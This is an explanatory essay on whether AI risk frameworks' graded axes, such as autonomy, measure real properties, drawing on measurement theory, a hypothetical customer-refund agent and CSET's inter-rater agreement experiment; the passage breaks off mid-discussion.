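# Do the few axes of AI risk frameworks measure real dimensions?

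## What does it mean to ask whether a risk axis is real?

People use AI risk frameworks to judge how much harm an AI system could do and how closely to watch it. Many frameworks rate each deployment (an AI system in a particular use, with its tools, permissions, users and oversight) on a few graded scales, or axes, such as autonomy, and derive its risk from those ratings. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, built several such frameworks with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security, using the same steps each time: choose characteristics that matter for policy, define levels for each, such as low, medium and high, and give every system one level per characteristic. An agency can then keep an inventory of its systems and decide which need attention first.

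Anyone can define three levels of a characteristic and sort AI systems into them, whether or not the characteristic is a real property that varies from system to system. Psychologists have worried about the same problem with their own scales, especially those for intelligence, for about a century, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

A customer-service agent illustrates the worry. On 30 November 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced new features for Amazon Connect Customer, its call-centre software. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that an agent on this platform can take a complaint about a wrong delivery, verify the order, confirm the mistake, generate a return address and issue the refund. It passes the case to a person only if the refund exceeds a limit that the business using it has set, or the case needs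 human judgment. Suppose a shop deploys this agent with a limit of 500 dollars.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. At level 4, approver, the agent involves the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state, or needs permission. This level fits the refund agent well if "the user" means the shop's staff, since the customer requesting the refund doesn't approve anything.

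Opacity, meaning how hard it is for people to find out why a system acted as it did, is harder to rate. AWS advertises that operators can see what the agent understood, which systems it accessed, how it reached its decisions and what it did, which suggests low opacity. But *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agent products, points out that a business that builds an agent on somebody else's platform cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves, which suggests high opacity. Choosing a single position on the axis therefore requires deciding which evidence counts.

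Affordances are the resources and opportunities for acting that a system has. The refund agent's affordances include looking up orders, processing refunds and updating customer records without a person stepping in, as AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) mentions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) separate affordances from permissions, which are the authorisations to use them. In their terms, the payment tool is an affordance and the 500-dollar limit is a permission. The shop's agent falls somewhere in the middle of the range of affordances, below an agent that can run any code it likes on the open internet.

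### Three things an axis could be

So the deployment now has a position, with "autonomy: 4" as its clearest coordinate. Autonomy here is a construct, the property that a measure is meant to capture, and the 4 is only a score. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use socioeconomic status as their example of a construct: nobody can observe it directly, so researchers infer it from income, wealth, education and occupation. Observable facts that serve as evidence in this way are indicators. For the refund agent's autonomy, plausible indicators are the size of the refund limit, the share of cases it closes without staff, and whether it starts cases unprompted. (It can. Wheatley describes it opening a return while the customer is still browsing the returns page.)

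One possibility is that autonomy is a latent variable, an unobserved property that shows itself in the pattern among the indicators because it causes them. In the standard notation, which VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, sets out, each indicator is

Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

where η is the latent property, λᵢ is the strength with which it drives indicator i, and εᵢ is random error. This makes a definite prediction about correlation. Two features correlate when deployments with more of one tend to have more of the other (or, if the correlation is negative, less). If every quantity is on a standard scale and the errors are independent, the correlation between two indicators equals the product of their strengths, so indicators with strengths of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. Hence the advice in *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) to use several indicators for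 each latent variable: if they converge with each other, and diverge from the indicators of other properties, that is evidence that they measure what they should.

The shop could now measure something new, such as how many minutes the agent works on a case before an employee looks at it. If autonomy is a latent property and this working time is one of its effects, the agent's position on the axis should roughly predict it. Deployments that score high on the old indicators should mostly score high on this one too. If the predictions were often wrong, either working time would be a poor indicator of autonomy or there would be no single property behind the old indicators.

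An axis could instead be a total, like a household's monthly spending. Rent and groceries add up to a figure that matters, but the total doesn't cause either of them. The formula then defines the construct from its indicators: η = λ₁X₁ + λ₂X₂ + …, sometimes with an error term. Psychometricians call this kind of measure formative, and the kind where the construct causes the indicators reflective. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes to score autonomy from an agent's orchestration code, the program that runs the model, without running the agent. If such a score adds up separate features of the code, it is a total. A total gives no reason to expect a particular result from the new measurement. The agent may have a high refund limit and still show every case to an employee within two minutes. The shop has to decide whether working time belongs in the sum, and that decision changes the construct,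 because the meaning of a formative construct depends on the nature of its indicators (*A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires*, 2025).

The axis could also be a label that sorts cases for a purpose. The shop might audit some of its agents weekly and others once a year, and call the first group "high autonomy". The label need not predict how long an agent works alone, unless the shop sorted the agents that way. A surprising measurement would matter only if it showed that an agent was on the wrong audit schedule.

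The predictions do not fully separate the three. Features can correlate because suppliers sell them together. A shop that buys the AWS package, for example, gets order checks, return addresses and refunds in one purchase, so a survey of many such shops would find these features together even if they had nothing else in common. Correlation is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a latent property of this kind.

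It is also easy to confuse one reading with another, because the word "autonomy" covers quite different instruments. Feng and colleagues look at the user's role. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* looks at code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports, among other things, how long the company's coding agent works on its own. If these instruments all measure one latent property, they should rank the same deployments in roughly the same order, but there is no reason to expect that if they are labels for different purposes.

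### Reliability and validity

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach et al., 2025) argues that AI evaluation now deals with concepts as abstract and contested as those of the social sciences, which makes it hard to know whether its instruments produce meaningful results.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. Suppose two employees independently place the refund agent on the autonomy scale, or one employee does it twice, a month apart. If the deployment hasn't changed, the answers should match. If the shop doubles the refund limit between the two ratings, a different score may be right. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A statistical model of teaching effectiveness scored him at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though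 his teaching can hardly have changed that much.

Validity is how well a score measures the construct it is said to measure and supports the use people make of it. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is always a matter of degree and has to be argued for with evidence.

A score cannot be valid without being reasonably reliable, partly for arithmetical reasons. Jacobs and Wallach write a measurement of a person's height as the true height plus an error. The autonomy score can be treated the same way, with its reliability defined as the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between deployments. If the errors are unrelated to everything else, the score's correlation with any other quantity cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. For example, a score with a reliability of 0.25 cannot correlate above 0.5 with wrongful refunds or customer complaints, even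 if the idea behind the scale is good.

Reliability alone does not show that an axis is real. A man who measures his height every morning in the same thick-soled shoes gets the same wrong height each time. Likewise, assessors who rate the refund agent's autonomy from the AWS product page will all give it the same score every time, whether a shop sends every refund to a manager or lets the agent issue refunds of up to 1,000 dollars on its own. Their scores agree because they are all rating the product description rather than the agent's autonomy in a particular shop.

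### Lists of harms and graded scales

Some frameworks, such as taxonomies of harms, list kinds of risk and have no axes. For the refund agent, a taxonomy might include wrongful payments, leaked customer records and unfair refusals. Such a list is faulty if it is incomplete or its kinds overlap, but using one assumes little about the world. Filing an incident under "leaked records" doesn't imply that leaks rank higher or lower than wrongful payments on some scale.

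A dimensional framework, which assigns graded positions, claims much more than an ungraded one. Placing one deployment at level 4 and another at level 2 implies that the first has more of some property, that the property is the same in both, and usually that the difference is relevant to risk. Each of these claims can be false even when every rater agrees on the numbers, so the question of whether an axis is real matters more for a dimensional framework.

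Some schemes combine categories with axes. Stix and colleagues sort scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems into three kinds, Deviation, Bounded Loss of Control and Strict Loss of Control, by plotting 12 scenarios from the literature on axes of severity and persistence, each running from 0 to 100. They call the axes arbitrary, use economic impact as a proxy in drawing them, and warn that the boundaries between the kinds are inexact. The scheme is unobjectionable as a way for policymakers to sort scenarios, but nothing in the construction of the scale supports concluding that a scenario at 60 is twice as severe as one at 30.

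### What hangs on the answer

The answer most immediately affects how we compare systems. Feng and colleagues give Devin, an agent that writes software, as an example of level 4, the same level as the refund agent. If autonomy is a latent property, the two have about the same amount of it, and we can learn something about one from experience with the other. This still requires the indicators to work the same way in both settings, which *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses as measurement invariance. If the 4 is a total, one agent may have reached it through money and the other through code, and they may share little besides the sum. If the 4 is a label, the two agents have in common the procedure used to assign it.

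Comparison is harder still for products, because one product can occupy several levels at once. Staufer and colleagues put HubSpot's Breeze agents at levels 1 to 3 while a business is designing them and at level 5 once they run on automatic triggers, so we have to compare deployments rather than products. Many people still want comparable scores. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists more reliable comparison across systems among the benefits of better measurement, and says that current benchmarks and audits often have weak construct validity for concepts such as deception.

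Whether an axis is real also matters to anyone who hopes to lower risk by moving a deployment along it. VanderWeele gives a medical example of how this can go wrong. Chang and colleagues scored 76,362 nurses on an index of social integration that added up attendance at religious services, participation in community groups, number of close friends and marital status. Over about two decades, nurses in the top quarter of the index had a 21 per cent lower rate of coronary heart disease than those in the bottom quarter. When the researchers examined the components one at a time, attending services more than once a week was associated with an 18 per cent lower rate, and the other three components showed almost no association. VanderWeele notes that even the association with attendance may not be causal. But if it is, raising social integration by one point has no definite effect on heart disease,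 because the effect depends on which component the point comes from.

The refund agent has the same problem, and a simulation shows part of it. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) describes a refund agent with access to email, customer records, the refund policy and a payment system. Over 200 requests it proposed 847 actions, of which the control software allowed 423, refused 312 and sent 112 to a person. Replaying the same actions with the refund limit raised from 500 to 1,000 dollars would have let through 89 of the refused ones, increasing the number of allowed actions by about a fifth. An agent of this kind stays at level 4 under either limit, since people still approve the exceptional cases, but the limit on what it can pay out unsupervised has doubled. Conversely, the shop could make its agent less autonomous by requiring sign-off on changes of address, and this probably wouldn't change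 the amount of money at risk from wrongful refunds.

Risk axes are also used to set rules. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues and requires stricter controls at higher ones. It cites the levels of driving automation as proof that regulation can be based on such scales. A rule can reasonably refer to a level that is only a label, as long as inspectors can agree on which deployments it covers and the extra controls suit them. A regulator who defends the rule by arguing that autonomy itself produces the danger also needs evidence that the levels track one property and that this property causes the harm.

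Lawmakers can also write rules that don't use the construct. From 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), businesses must try to connect a customer who is stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call back. An inspector can check this with a clock and a call log, without deciding whether the agent is at level 3 or level 4. The rule is narrow as a result, and doesn't cover harms such as the agent paying a refund to the wrong person.

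## Which axes do the frameworks use, and how were they chosen?

Most frameworks grade versions of the same few things: how much people control a system, what it can do to its surroundings, how hard or varied its tasks are, and where it operates. They differ in how many axes they give to each, whether the axes have levels, and what they mean by words such as "autonomy".

### What the frameworks grade

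Nearly all of the frameworks cover human control. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade it on an autonomy axis with six levels. At A.0, the system can do only what its principal (the person or group directing it) dictates. At A.1, it carries out a single automated task, and at A.2, a range of tasks while the principal stands ready to take over. At A.3, it handles most tasks but needs the principal for critical decisions. At A.4, it handles all tasks in certain circumstances, and at A.5, it handles all tasks without oversight. They adapted these levels from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale for self-driving cars.

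*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines its levels by the user's role rather than by the tasks. At level 1 (operator), the user plans and the agent helps on request. At level 2 (collaborator), the user and the agent plan and work in parallel, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3 (consultant), the user can comment and ask for changes but may have no way to take over. Level 4 (approver) fits the refund agent. At level 5 (observer), the user can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

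Other frameworks divide human control into parts. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) scores independence from intervention and independence from oversight separately, each from 0 to 5, because a system may rarely need help but still need frequent watching, for example to satisfy the law. *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) separates decision authority (who makes the decisions) from process autonomy (how far the system runs without intervention or supervision), and its third axis is accountability (who answers for what the system does). It doesn't number levels, but it names thresholds, such as the point at which people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples.

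A system's impact is harder to separate from its environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the two in an axis called efficacy. They grade an agent's impact as observation only, minor, intermediate or comprehensive, and its environment as simulated, mediated or physical, and then read the score from a grid. An agent with minor impact in a physical environment scores E.3, as does one with comprehensive control of a simulation. The refund agent fits this grid badly. "Mediated" means the agent affects the outside world only through people, and "physical" means it can handle tangible objects. The refund agent moves real money without relying on people or handling objects. If we call its impact minor, it scores E.2 in the mediated column and E.3 in the physical one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grid as initial guidance that needs refining.

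Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research treat these matters separately. Besides affordances and permissions, they consider the deployment context, which consists of a use case and an environment. For example, an army might use one system to transliterate archive documents and another to help select targets. The environment is the same, but the use cases differ, and so do the risks. Stix and colleagues do not define levels for any of the three, but they single out high-stakes contexts such as critical infrastructure and AI research.

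Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use two axes for tasks. Goal complexity runs from having no goal, through breaking a goal into subgoals, to generating new goals without limit. Generality runs from mastering one task, such as a single game, to doing everything human minds can do. Porter and colleagues use depth (how many steps a task has and how complex they are) and breadth (how many types of task the system performs). They also score how diverse and how changeable the environment is, how well the system adapts to uncertainty, and underspecification (how far its engineers left it to work out its task from data or broad objectives). In total, their framework has eight dimensions with six levels each, which gives about 1.7 million possible combinations. Users plot a system's levels on a radar chart.

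The OECD's 2022 classification framework is broader still, with five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. Each is a group of characteristics rather than a single scale. Autonomy, for example, is one of the characteristics under task and output.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) organises a survey of evaluation methods around five dimensions of "agenticness": environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (staying consistent across memory, context and intent).

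Some schemes classify risks rather than deployments. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Its causal taxonomy sorts each risk by entity (whether a human or an AI caused it), intent (whether it was an expected result of pursuing a goal) and timing (whether it arose before or after deployment). *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses seven dimensions, including intent, entity, and whether the harm spills over to outsiders. These are dimensions in a weaker sense than graded scales are, because most have two or three values, often with no order between them. Entity, for example, doesn't rank human-caused risks above or below AI-caused ones. Like lists of harms, these dimensions therefore require fewer assumptions than graded scales do.

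The table groups the axes by what they are roughly about. Two axes in the same column need not measure the same property.

| Framework | Human control | Power to act | Tasks and goals | Setting | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | autonomy | efficacy | goal complexity, generality | (part of efficacy) | – |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | autonomy | – | – | – | – |
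| Engin and Hand | decision authority, process autonomy | – | – | – | accountability |
| Porter and colleagues | independence from intervention, independence from oversight | – | depth, breadth | environmental diversity, environmental dynamism | underspecification, adaptiveness |
| Stix and colleagues | permissions | affordances | – | deployment context | – |
| OECD | (part of task and output) | – | task and output | economic context, people and planet | data and input, AI model |
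| Lassiter and Bent | autonomy | environmental interaction | goal-directed behaviour | – | learning and adaptation, temporal coherence |
| Slattery and colleagues | – | – | – | – | entity, intent, timing |
| Chin | – | – | – | – | intent, competency, entity, polarity, linearity, reach, order |

### How the designers chose the axes

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel looked for common properties in seven definitions of AI agents that computer scientists published between 1995 and 2024. They found autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity in all seven. They also included generality, which isn't explicit in every definition, partly because researchers on advanced AI have long been interested in it. This is good evidence of how computer scientists think of agents, but weaker evidence for axes, because a definition describes what agents have in common and an axis has to measure how they differ. Even if all four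 properties appeared in every definition, they could still be correlated across agents.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* relies on a thought experiment. It describes how a developer could build one agent at each of the five levels, keeping the model, tools, environment and research request the same. For example, the level 3 version asks the user which literature to explore further, while the level 4 version interrupts the user only when it meets something like a login screen. This is a convincing argument that autonomy can vary while capability stays the same, but a thought experiment can't show whether the two vary separately among the agents that companies sell.

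Engin and Hand want regulators to treat AI risk categories as adjustable thresholds on underlying dimensions, as doctors and lenders do in their fields. Doctors combine height and weight into the body mass index and set the boundaries of "overweight" and "obese" at 25 and 30. Lenders score borrowers continuously and move the cut-off for a loan as the economy changes. The analogy makes the AI axes seem more measurable than they are. Height and weight have standard instruments and units, but Engin and Hand list quantifying a system's position on their axes among the problems still to solve.

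Porter and colleagues did the most work with users. They drew on 25 demonstrator projects that ran between 2019 and 2024 in fields from healthcare to mining, on older scales of autonomy, and on the literature about AI agents. They also matched their dimensions to phrases in the OECD's definition of an AI system. Two co-authors who hadn't written the levels then tried them on ChatGPT and the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, and 16 researchers and practitioners applied them to systems such as robotaxis and medical triage tools. In the first round, four of the seven evaluators found the process easy or said it took only some effort. After the team clarified the wording, all nine evaluators in the second round said the same. Fifteen of the 16 thought the framework could be useful in their work. These answers show that people can use the eight dimensions and like having them, but two of the dimensions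 could still measure the same thing.

Stix and colleagues chose their axes for practical reasons. They would have preferred to use the capabilities that could lead to a loss of control, but found that researchers don't agree on which capabilities those are, what they consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. But an organisation can already decide which tools and authorisations to give a system. The OECD relied on a group of experts and a public consultation to choose its axes, and CSET has since tested how consistently people apply the OECD's framework.

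Slattery and colleagues worked from data in the form of documents. They began with Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy, which sorts the ways AI could become dangerous by timing and cause, because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited. They used it to code a sample of risks, changed the categories where risks didn't fit, and repeated this over three rounds until the categories were stable. They could then code 1,480 of the 1,725 risks, or 86 per cent. Of the other 245, 136 came with too little information, and 87 didn't meet their definition of a risk (one entry read only "Governance - Regulation").

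The 86 per cent is high partly because each of the three categories has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. About 21 per cent of the coded risks went into "other" for entity, 25 per cent for timing and, by subtraction, about 30 per cent for intent. A single person coded each risk, and Slattery and colleagues note that they have not tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way. The results also describe what people write about. In the documents, 62 per cent of the risks arise after deployment and 13 per cent before it, and Slattery and colleagues are careful not to treat these shares as frequencies of harm.

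None of these frameworks reports deriving its axes from measured covariation among deployments. That would require scoring many deployments on many specific features, calculating which features go together, and only then deciding how many axes are needed to describe the pattern. Engin and Hand do say in a figure caption that their axes are separable in theory but often correlated in practice, though they give no numbers. Porter and colleagues also remark that depth and breadth often intertwine.

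Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do publish scores for four systems, which is enough to try the calculation:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

We can't infer how the axes relate in general from four systems that the designers picked as illustrations and scored themselves. Across these four, efficacy and goal complexity have a correlation of 0.94, which might suggest that they are one property. Autonomy and generality have a correlation of −0.43, but leaving out AlphaGo changes it to −0.87. We can't infer the general relationships from the scores of INSYTE's 16 evaluators either, since its eight dimensions have 28 correlations among them.

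Most of these designers make no claim about latent variables, so it would be unfair to hold them to one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their framework preliminary and say that choosing and validating metrics for each axis remains a significant undertaking. They describe the four properties as constitutive of agency, which is a claim about what agency consists of and not about a hidden cause. Porter and colleagues want to help engineers, regulators and the public talk to one another. They suggest that a user who can't decide between two adjacent levels could pick the higher one, so as not to underestimate the risk. This is sensible for a cautious safety team, but it would bias the scores upwards if we treated them as measurements. Engin and Hand go furthest when they write of "the continuous dimensions underlying AI systems' behavior", which sounds like a claim about the systems themselves,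 but the analogies they offer don't establish it.

### One name for several properties

Psychologists call it the jingle fallacy to assume that two measures capture the same property because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy to assume that they capture different properties because their names differ. The American psychologist Truman Kelley described both in a 1927 book on educational measurement. Slattery and colleagues see the same confusion in lists of AI risks, where "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

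"Autonomy" is the most obvious case of jingle among the axes, since the same word is used for two different properties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They mention another sense, the range of actions open to an agent, but set it aside. A script that copies files every night is autonomous in the first sense but not the second, because it runs without a human but can only do one thing.

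The companies that build agents differ in a similar way. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which is about working without the user's involvement. They also quote Anthropic's definition, which is about the model directing its own process and deciding how to use its tools. An agent could meet Anthropic's definition while asking its user for approval at every step.

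*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as a design decision, the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user. But the paper's proposed test could partly measure capability, which the definition was meant to keep out. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then gradually adds user involvement until the agent reaches a chosen success rate, and assigns a level according to the help it needed. If two agents have the same rules about when to consult the user but one has a weaker model, the weaker one may need more help to reach that rate and so receive a lower level.

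An older meaning of autonomy comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes their view that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning. By this standard, the file-copying script has no autonomy, while a program that taught itself a game could have a lot, even if a person approved each move.

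The level numbers have the same problem as the name. Porter and colleagues note that a level 3 car on one automotive scale has a human ready to take over, whereas a level 3 ship on a maritime scale does not. They also report that a minister said in a UK Parliament debate that the SAE levels "lack the precision needed for technical standards". Some US states have nevertheless used the levels in legislation. The minister's objection is a problem for the ARC framework, which takes driving automation as its precedent.

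### Several names for one property

Jangle is harder to demonstrate, because we have to show that two names refer to one property. The refund agent's 500-dollar limit illustrates the problem. For Stix and colleagues, the limit is a permission. For Engin and Hand, it helps determine decision authority, because it affects whether the agent or an employee makes the final decision on a refund. Porter and colleagues would count the refunds that go to staff under independence from intervention, and in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* those same refunds help make the user an approver. Someone who scored the agent on all four axes might think they had four pieces of evidence about its risk, even though one software setting had influenced all four scores.

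The frameworks also classify tools under different concepts. Stix and colleagues call access to tools an affordance, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that tools affect efficacy, and Lassiter and Bent put them under environmental interaction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* rates an agent with few tools as low in agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" for something close to what Porter and colleagues call underspecification, which Porter and colleagues describe as freedom from the engineer rather than from the operator.

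Porter and colleagues themselves also say that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's goal complexity aligns with their own depth, and generality with their breadth. The second pairing is doubtful, because breadth depends on how many types of task a system performs, and generality on how different those tasks are. The refund agent performs at least five types of task, from verifying orders to updating customer records. That is enough for level 4 of breadth, where a system performs "many" types (Porter and colleagues suggest fewer than five for lower levels). But the same agent reaches only G.2 on the generality axis, because its tasks are closely related and all belong to customer service. A chatbot that only answers questions, but on any subject, could score low on breadth and high on generality.

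Matching descriptions are evidence, but not proof, that two axes measure the same property. A better check would be to score the same deployments on both axes and see whether the scores agree.

### The refund agent and a calculator

Even two axes with the same name can rank the same two systems differently. Suppose the shop has a second agent, modelled on an example in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Its only tool is a calculator, and it runs continuously in the background of the shop's accounting program, doing many sums without supervision. The paper describes such an agent as high in autonomy and low in agency. If the staff can only read its logs or switch it off, it belongs at level 5, one level above the refund agent.

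On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy axis, the refund agent fits A.4 because it handles ordinary cases from start to finish and leaves the exceptions to people. The calculator agent performs a single automated task, which is how Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe A.1, so the refund agent now ranks well above it.

| | Refund agent | Calculator agent | More autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | 4 | 5 | calculator agent |
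| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.4 | A.1 | refund agent |

One could argue that the calculator agent does everything in its job description without oversight, which would make it A.5 and restore the first order. The wording of the levels allows this, and the published scores neither confirm it nor rule it out. AlphaGo can only play Go, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it at A.3, noting that people have to start and end its games. The difficulty probably comes from the SAE scale. A car has a fairly fixed list of driving tasks, such as steering and braking, so one can ask whether it performs all of them. Nobody has written such a list for agents in general, and "the majority of tasks" has no definite meaning until somebody does.

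If the shop decided to watch its most autonomous agent most closely, its choice of framework would therefore determine which agent that was. Under the user-role levels, it would be the calculator agent, which can't make payments. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* doesn't recommend judging risk by autonomy alone, and it treats agency as something that can be governed separately. A shop that used only the paper's autonomy levels would miss the refund agent's access to money.

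## Do different people place the same system at the same point?

People using the same framework can place the same deployment at different levels, because they have to interpret the levels themselves. In the largest experiment on this, people agreed fairly often about an AI system's impact but seldom about its autonomy.

### How to measure agreement

The obvious measure is the percentage of cases on which two raters give the same answer, but it is misleading when one answer is very common. Imagine that two raters each sort 100 AI systems by autonomy. Each rater calls 85 systems medium, 10 low and 5 high, and they give the same answer for 80 of them. This sounds good, but two people who handed out the same labels at random would also agree on most systems, because both would say "medium" so often. Their expected agreement is

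0.85² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.735

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the raters' improvement over chance with the largest improvement they could have made:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the expected agreement. Here κ = (0.80 − 0.735) / (1 − 0.735), or about 0.25. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement at the level of chance gives 0. If both raters had used each level for a third of the systems, the same 80 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.70.

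The correction matters because the rare cases are often the ones a regulator cares about. The 80 agreements could be 75 systems that both raters call medium and 5 that both call low. Each rater would then list five high-autonomy systems, and no system would be on both lists.

One objection to kappa is that it can be low even for careful raters when most of the cases are alike. If 85 of the systems really are medium, careful raters will use that label often, and much of their agreement will count as chance in the formula. Kappa therefore depends on the raters, the scale and the sample, so we should be careful when comparing kappas from studies with different mixes of cases.

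On a graded scale, the distance between the raters' scores also matters. Weighted kappa penalises a disagreement in proportion to that distance (linear weights) or to its square (quadratic weights). The choice of weights can change the result a lot. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 18 controls, differed by one level on 11, and differed by more than one level on the remaining control. Kappa was 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights.

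Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of raters, even if some skip some cases. It is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Krippendorff's rule of thumb that an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and an alpha between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

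For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the things rated:

ICC = (variance between systems) / (variance between systems + variance from raters and error)

This is the reliability of a single rating. Like kappa, it falls when the systems hardly differ, however careful the raters are.

### The CSET experiment

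Aiken (2021), in *Classifying AI Systems*, reports an experiment in which CSET tested four frameworks. Frameworks A, B and C each had two axes, autonomy and impact. All three graded impact as high, medium or low, but they named the levels of autonomy differently:

| Framework | Levels of autonomy |
|---|---|
| A | high, medium, low, none |
| B | significant, some, minimal |
| C | action, decision, perception |

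In Framework C, a system has action autonomy if it carries out an action without a person. It has decision autonomy if it produces a prediction or recommendation that a person must act on, and perception autonomy if it only flags information for a person to evaluate. Framework D, an early version of the OECD's framework, had nine dimensions, including autonomy, impact, the system's industrial sector, its intended user and the structure of its data.

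CSET recruited 361 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and they made 1,831 classifications. CSET tested Framework A in September 2020 and the other three frameworks in December. Each person used one framework to classify three to five systems from short written descriptions. The systems included the Aegis missile defence system, the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, a credit scorer, and software that finds icebergs in satellite images. Most respondents were lay people, and only 13 per cent reported high familiarity with AI. The whole survey took them just under 11 minutes on average.

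Aiken counts a rating as consistent if at least 65 per cent of respondents chose the same level, and as accurate if at least 65 per cent chose the level that experts had chosen. Framework C did best of the two-axis frameworks. Respondents using it rated impact consistently for five of eight systems, but autonomy for only two. On average, they matched the experts on 73 per cent of impact ratings and 48 per cent of autonomy ratings. Under Framework D, respondents rated autonomy consistently for one of seven systems.

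People's performance also varied across the nine dimensions of Framework D. They did fairly well on a system's context, such as its sector and users, but badly on technical matters. For three systems, their answers about data structure were no better than random. None of the four frameworks had an axis for opacity, so the experiment didn't test whether people agree about it.

#### What the 65 per cent threshold means

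Aiken chose 65 per cent to be confident, allowing for sampling error, that more than half of users would pick the same level. This standard is modest, because a rating can count as consistent even when most pairs of people disagree about it. If 65 per cent of respondents call a system medium and the rest split evenly between low and high, two respondents picked at random will agree only 48 per cent of the time (0.65² + 0.175² + 0.175²).

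The threshold also doesn't correct for chance, so a shared habit can look like agreement about the systems. Respondents using Framework D judged whether each system performs a critical activity, meaning one whose interruption would have serious consequences for health, safety or essential services. They reached a consistent, accurate answer for most systems. But Aiken notes that they seemed reluctant to call any AI system non-critical, and that more of them called the credit scorer critical than not, against the experts' view. People who answer "critical" regardless of the description will agree very often without distinguishing between systems. A kappa calculated across the systems would reveal this, but the report doesn't give one.

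It does give the percentage of pairs of respondents who agreed, again without correcting for chance. The highest figure was 94 per cent, for the impact of Aegis under Frameworks B and C. The lowest was 28 per cent, under Framework A, for the autonomy of both a detector of people in distress at sea and a tool that scores the quality of face images. Framework A has four levels of autonomy, so people who picked a level at random would have agreed 25 per cent of the time.

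However, the threshold may understate how much respondents agreed on autonomy. When Aiken lowered it to a simple majority, the share of systems with a consistent autonomy rating more than doubled under Frameworks B and C and tripled under D. So a majority of respondents often chose the same level, but not a large enough majority for an agency to rely on one person's rating.

#### Rubrics and names for levels

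Some users of Framework A could also consult a rubric, a table summarising the levels, as they worked. Those without the rubric matched the experts on 43 per cent of ratings, significantly less often than those who had it. This comparison is the experiment's clearest evidence about the effect of design, because both groups used the same framework and CSET assigned people to them at random.

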